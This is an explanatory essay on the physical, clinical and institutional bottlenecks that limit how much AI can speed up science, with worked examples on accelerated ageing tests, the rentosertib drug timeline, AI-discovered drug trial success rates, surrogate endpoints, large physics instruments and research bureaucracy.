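Extra equipment helps least when each experiment depends on the one before. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the result of each step determines which of ten experiments to do next. A laboratory could save time by running all the possible next experiments in advance. Covering three steps at once takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 experiments, and covering four takes 1,111. A laboratory that can run a thousand experiments at once would therefore need four rounds instead of ten, so it would be only 2.5 times faster. Covering all ten steps in one round would take over a billion experiments.

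Better reasoning could help more than extra robots here. If an AI could rule out all but two of the possible experiments at each step, 1,023 experiments would cover the whole project in a single round. This works only if the later experiments don't need anything that the earlier ones produce, such as mice to breed from.

New tools can sometimes remove experimental steps. Combining altered genes from several strains of mice used to take generations of breeding. In 2013 biologists used CRISPR to alter two genes directly in mouse embryos. This made much of that breeding unnecessary, though the mice still took just as long to grow up.

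### How to age a product ten years in 38 days

Manufacturers can't wait ten years to find out whether a product lasts ten years. They can often test wear faster by leaving out the idle time between uses. Someone with an artificial hip takes roughly a million steps a year on it, and a machine that simulates one step a second can reach a million in about 12 days.

For chemical damage, engineers usually raise the temperature, because most reactions go faster when they are hot. The Arrhenius formula estimates how much faster:

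speed-up = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Ea is the *activation energy*, the energy barrier the damaging reaction has to cross. Boltzmann's constant k is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin, and both temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15).

Suppose a part will be used at 25 °C, and the reaction that damages it has an activation energy of 0.7 eV. If engineers test the part at 85 °C, the reaction should run about 96 times faster, since Ea/k is about 8,123 K and exp[8,123 × (1/298.15 − 1/358.15)] ≈ 96. Ten years of damage should therefore take about 38 days.

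The amount of use the test represents depends heavily on the activation energy. If the true value is 0.6 eV, the speed-up is only 50 and the 38-day test represents about five years of use, compared with about 19 years if it is 0.8 eV. Engineers can estimate the value by testing at several temperatures, but the coolest tests take the longest.

A more serious problem is that heat can cause a different kind of damage. An egg kept at 85 °C cooks instead of aging 96 times faster. In a lithium-ion battery, such heat can break down a protective layer on one electrode that would survive at room temperature. Heat can also hide damage, because it speeds up some reactions less than others. A second reaction in the same part with an activation energy of 0.3 eV would speed up only sevenfold, so after 38 days the part would have ten years of one kind of damage and nine months of the other. If the second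 kind is what eventually breaks the part, the test will greatly overestimate how long the part lasts.

An AI could help by predicting reactions or by detecting early damage too slight for people to notice. Someone would still have to compare its predictions with parts that had aged normally, at least for new materials.

### Rentosertib, from target to patients

Drug development includes nearly every kind of delay. *Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (IPF) gradually scars the lungs, and patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a protein called TNIK that seemed to drive the scarring, and then to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks the protein.

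| Stage | Date | Details |
|---|---|---|
| AI selects TNIK as the target | About 2019 | |
| Company picks a molecule to develop | About 18 months later | After tests on cells and animals |
| Phase 1 trial | Began in 2022, about 30 months after the target | 78 healthy volunteers |
| Phase 2a trial | 2023 to 2024 | 71 patients, treated for 12 weeks |
| Phase 3 trial | Began in July 2026 | 320 patients planned, treated for 52 weeks |

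The 18 months come from *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and the 30 months from *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that the work done in those 18 months traditionally takes two and a half to four years. If so, the company saved between one and two and a half years. It also says that its projects make and test only 60 to 200 molecules each, so the AI probably saved laboratory work as well as thinking time.

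*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Phase 2a trial, in which patients were randomly assigned to one of three doses (18 patients each) or a placebo (17 patients). The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common in every group, though some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The team also measured *forced vital capacity*, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml on the placebo (−116.1 to 75.6).

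That is promising for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines. But by a rough calculation from those intervals, the difference between the two groups was 119 ml, give or take about 130 ml, so chance could still explain it. The trial was too small and too short to show whether the treatment works, and Xu and colleagues call for larger, longer trials.

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient in the Phase 3 trial had received a dose. Even if all 320 patients had joined that day, their year of treatment would have ended in September 2027, no matter how much computing power was available.

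According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years from target to approval, with a median of 8.3 years for the clinical stage alone. Cutting two years from a 12-year project makes it 1.2 times faster. Insilico also saved time later by going straight from Phase 2a to Phase 3 in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. Any company could skip the usual middle trial, with or without AI, if the regulator agreed and the company accepted the risk.

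The long wait also slows the AI's learning. The first evidence from patients about TNIK came roughly five years after the AI chose it. Zitnik notes that AI systems in biomedicine have to learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. A system that designs drugs could produce a thousand ideas before it learned whether its first one worked.

### How AI-designed drugs do in each phase

The most widely cited figures come from the Boston Consulting Group, which followed AI-discovered molecules up to the end of 2023. The typical lengths below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

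| Phase | Main question | Typical length | Success rate of AI-discovered drugs | Usual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | Several months to 2 years | About 40% | 29–40% |
| 3 | Does it work in a large trial? | 1 to 4 years | Too few results to say | |

About 70% of all drugs move on from Phase 1, according to an FDA figure quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), so the 88% is less impressive than it looks. Some of the difference may also come from which projects the companies chose. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI projects use well-understood biology and chemistry, which makes safety problems less likely.

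BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares the AI companies' 40% success rate in Phase 2 with a current industry average of 29%, but those companies had completed only ten Phase 2 trials. Even if the true rate were 29%, ten trials would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* gives a plausible reason for the drop in success from Phase 1 to Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether hitting the target helps patients, which depends on biology that nobody fully understands.

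Several AI projects have failed at this point or before it. Recursion's drug REC-994 showed limited benefit, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, and a drug for ALS from Verge Genomics never got past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). A September 2026 review calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" (reported in Primack and Rychlewski, 2026, *AI is not yet driving drug development*).

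No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, which the FDA is due to decide on in mid-March 2027. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison with an existing drug, Sotyktu, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for Sotyktu. People dispute whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered, because its developers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. It is good evidence that software can help design a better molecule, but weak evidence that AI can find the right target, because Sotyktu had already shown that blocking the same target works.

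If AI improves only Phase 1, it will mostly lengthen the queue for Phase 2. Suppose 85 out of 100 candidates pass Phase 1 instead of 50. If 40% of those then pass Phase 2, 34 get through instead of 20, but companies have to pay for 70% more Phase 2 trials, and each takes as long as before. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares this to sports cars stuck behind a slow toll booth. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* reports that the number of drugs in development has doubled while US approvals have stayed at several dozen a year. Formation Bio has a commercial interest in this argument, but the figures come from the FDA and an industry database.

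Choosing better targets would help much more. Suppose a company tries one drug after another for the same disease, and each Phase 2 trial takes two years. If better targets raised the success rate from 29% to 60%, the average wait for a success would fall from nearly seven years to just over three, even though each trial would still take two years.

### When a quick measurement stands in for a slow outcome

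IPF patients want to live longer and breathe more easily, but a trial that measures survival takes years. Researchers therefore often use a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement they expect to predict the outcome patients care about. The rentosertib trial used lung capacity as a surrogate, and the drug may have improved it, but AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) describes the results on quality of life as largely inconclusive.

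A good surrogate, meaning an early measurement that predicts a later outcome, can save years. Once researchers could measure the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, they could judge a new drug within months instead of waiting for patients to develop AIDS or die.

Relying on a bad surrogate can kill patients. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that made the heartbeat regular. A large trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo, so the drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the surrogate, a regular heartbeat.

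An AI could search old trial records for measurements that predict survival better than today's surrogates. But it could learn only from trials that recorded both the measurement and patients' survival, and a surrogate that works for one type of drug may fail for another that affects the body differently. The first drug of a new type would therefore still need a long trial. Later drugs of the same type might not, so a reliable surrogate would save the most time on those.

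### Instruments that take decades to build

Answering some questions in physics requires a machine that doesn't exist yet. CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and its first beam circulated in 2008, even though its tunnel already existed. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection damaged its magnets and shut it down for over a year. Construction of the James Webb Space Telescope began in 2004, and it launched in December 2021. The partners in ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006. In 2024, the project postponed the start of its research to 2034.

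Money, politics and mistakes caused part of these delays, so better planning and more capable robots could probably shorten them. Building several machines at once wouldn't always help. Ten copies of the collider would collect data ten times as fast but couldn't reach a higher energy.

In the meantime, AI can get more out of the instruments physicists already have. Smidt describes several uses at LIGO, the pair of detectors that first observed gravitational waves, where machine learning has helped keep the mirrors steady and reduce noise in the laser light. Even a small increase in range is valuable, because the number of events a detector can pick up grows with the volume of space it covers. If it can detect collisions between black holes 10% further away, it covers 1.1³ ≈ 1.33 times the volume and should record about a third more events.

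Neural networks also search LIGO's data for signals within seconds and help send out public alerts. Astronomers need these alerts quickly because they can't repeat a cosmic collision and have to point their telescopes at it before any light fades.

At the Large Hadron Collider, about one collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson, so most of the work is separating rare events from ordinary ones. If S is the number of genuine events and B is the number of ordinary events that look like them, the strength of the evidence is roughly S/√B. Both numbers grow in proportion to running time. An algorithm that removes half of the lookalikes without losing any genuine events therefore halves the running time needed for the same strength of evidence, which is a large saving on a machine that costs billions to run.

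In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne showed that an AI trained in simulation could control the magnets that hold the hot plasma inside a real experimental fusion device. This control helps physicists run more ambitious experiments on existing machines, but it doesn't replace ITER, which should show how a much larger plasma behaves.

Smidt also reports that researchers used AI to search for new detector layouts and found dozens that should be more sensitive than the planned next-generation designs, but would be expensive and difficult to build. AI can now improve the plans for an observatory much faster than people can build one.

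### Waiting for people

Blekhman, a biologist, lists delays that have little to do with nature. Getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and the application may fail. Researchers then need approval for work on people or animals, and legal agreements before universities can share data. Instruments arrive late, shared facilities have waiting lists, and journals can take months just to find reviewers.

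A hypothetical mouse study, with times in months, shows how much each kind of delay can matter. Blekhman suggests that funders could decide on grants in four weeks and that journals could review and publish papers in two weeks.

| Stage | Now | Instant analysis | Faster institutions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Approval for animal work | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Breeding the mice | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
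| Letting them age | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Analysis and writing | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Peer review | 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 48 | 42 | 26.5 | 20.5 |

AI that did the analysis and writing instantly would make this project 1.1 times faster, while quicker institutions would make it 1.8 times faster. Together they would make it 2.3 times faster, and nearly all the remaining time would be spent on the mice. A whole laboratory would gain less than the table shows, because scientists usually work on other projects while they wait for a grant.

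Blekhman's best example is Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The AI that designs drugs is only one of the six parts of its platform. Much of the speed comes from its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance, and vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that institutions can choose to remove many of these delays, just as companies eventually reorganised their work around computers.

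Drug trials may be harder to reorganise. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, fears that AI will speed up the statistics and paperwork but not the work of setting up hundreds of trial sites and enrolling patients. Another investor, Robert Nelsen, wants regulatory reform and more biological data. But some of the rules protect people, and an ethics committee that approved everything in a day would miss dangerous experiments.

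The Covid-19 vaccines show how much delays can shrink when governments and companies treat them as urgent. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine that December. The companies overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another, and they began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccine worked.

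The trial also finished quickly because the disease was spreading fast. Among more than 43,000 participants, 170 had caught Covid by November, 162 of them in the placebo group. If infections had been a hundred times rarer, the trial would have needed millions of participants or many more years to record as many cases.
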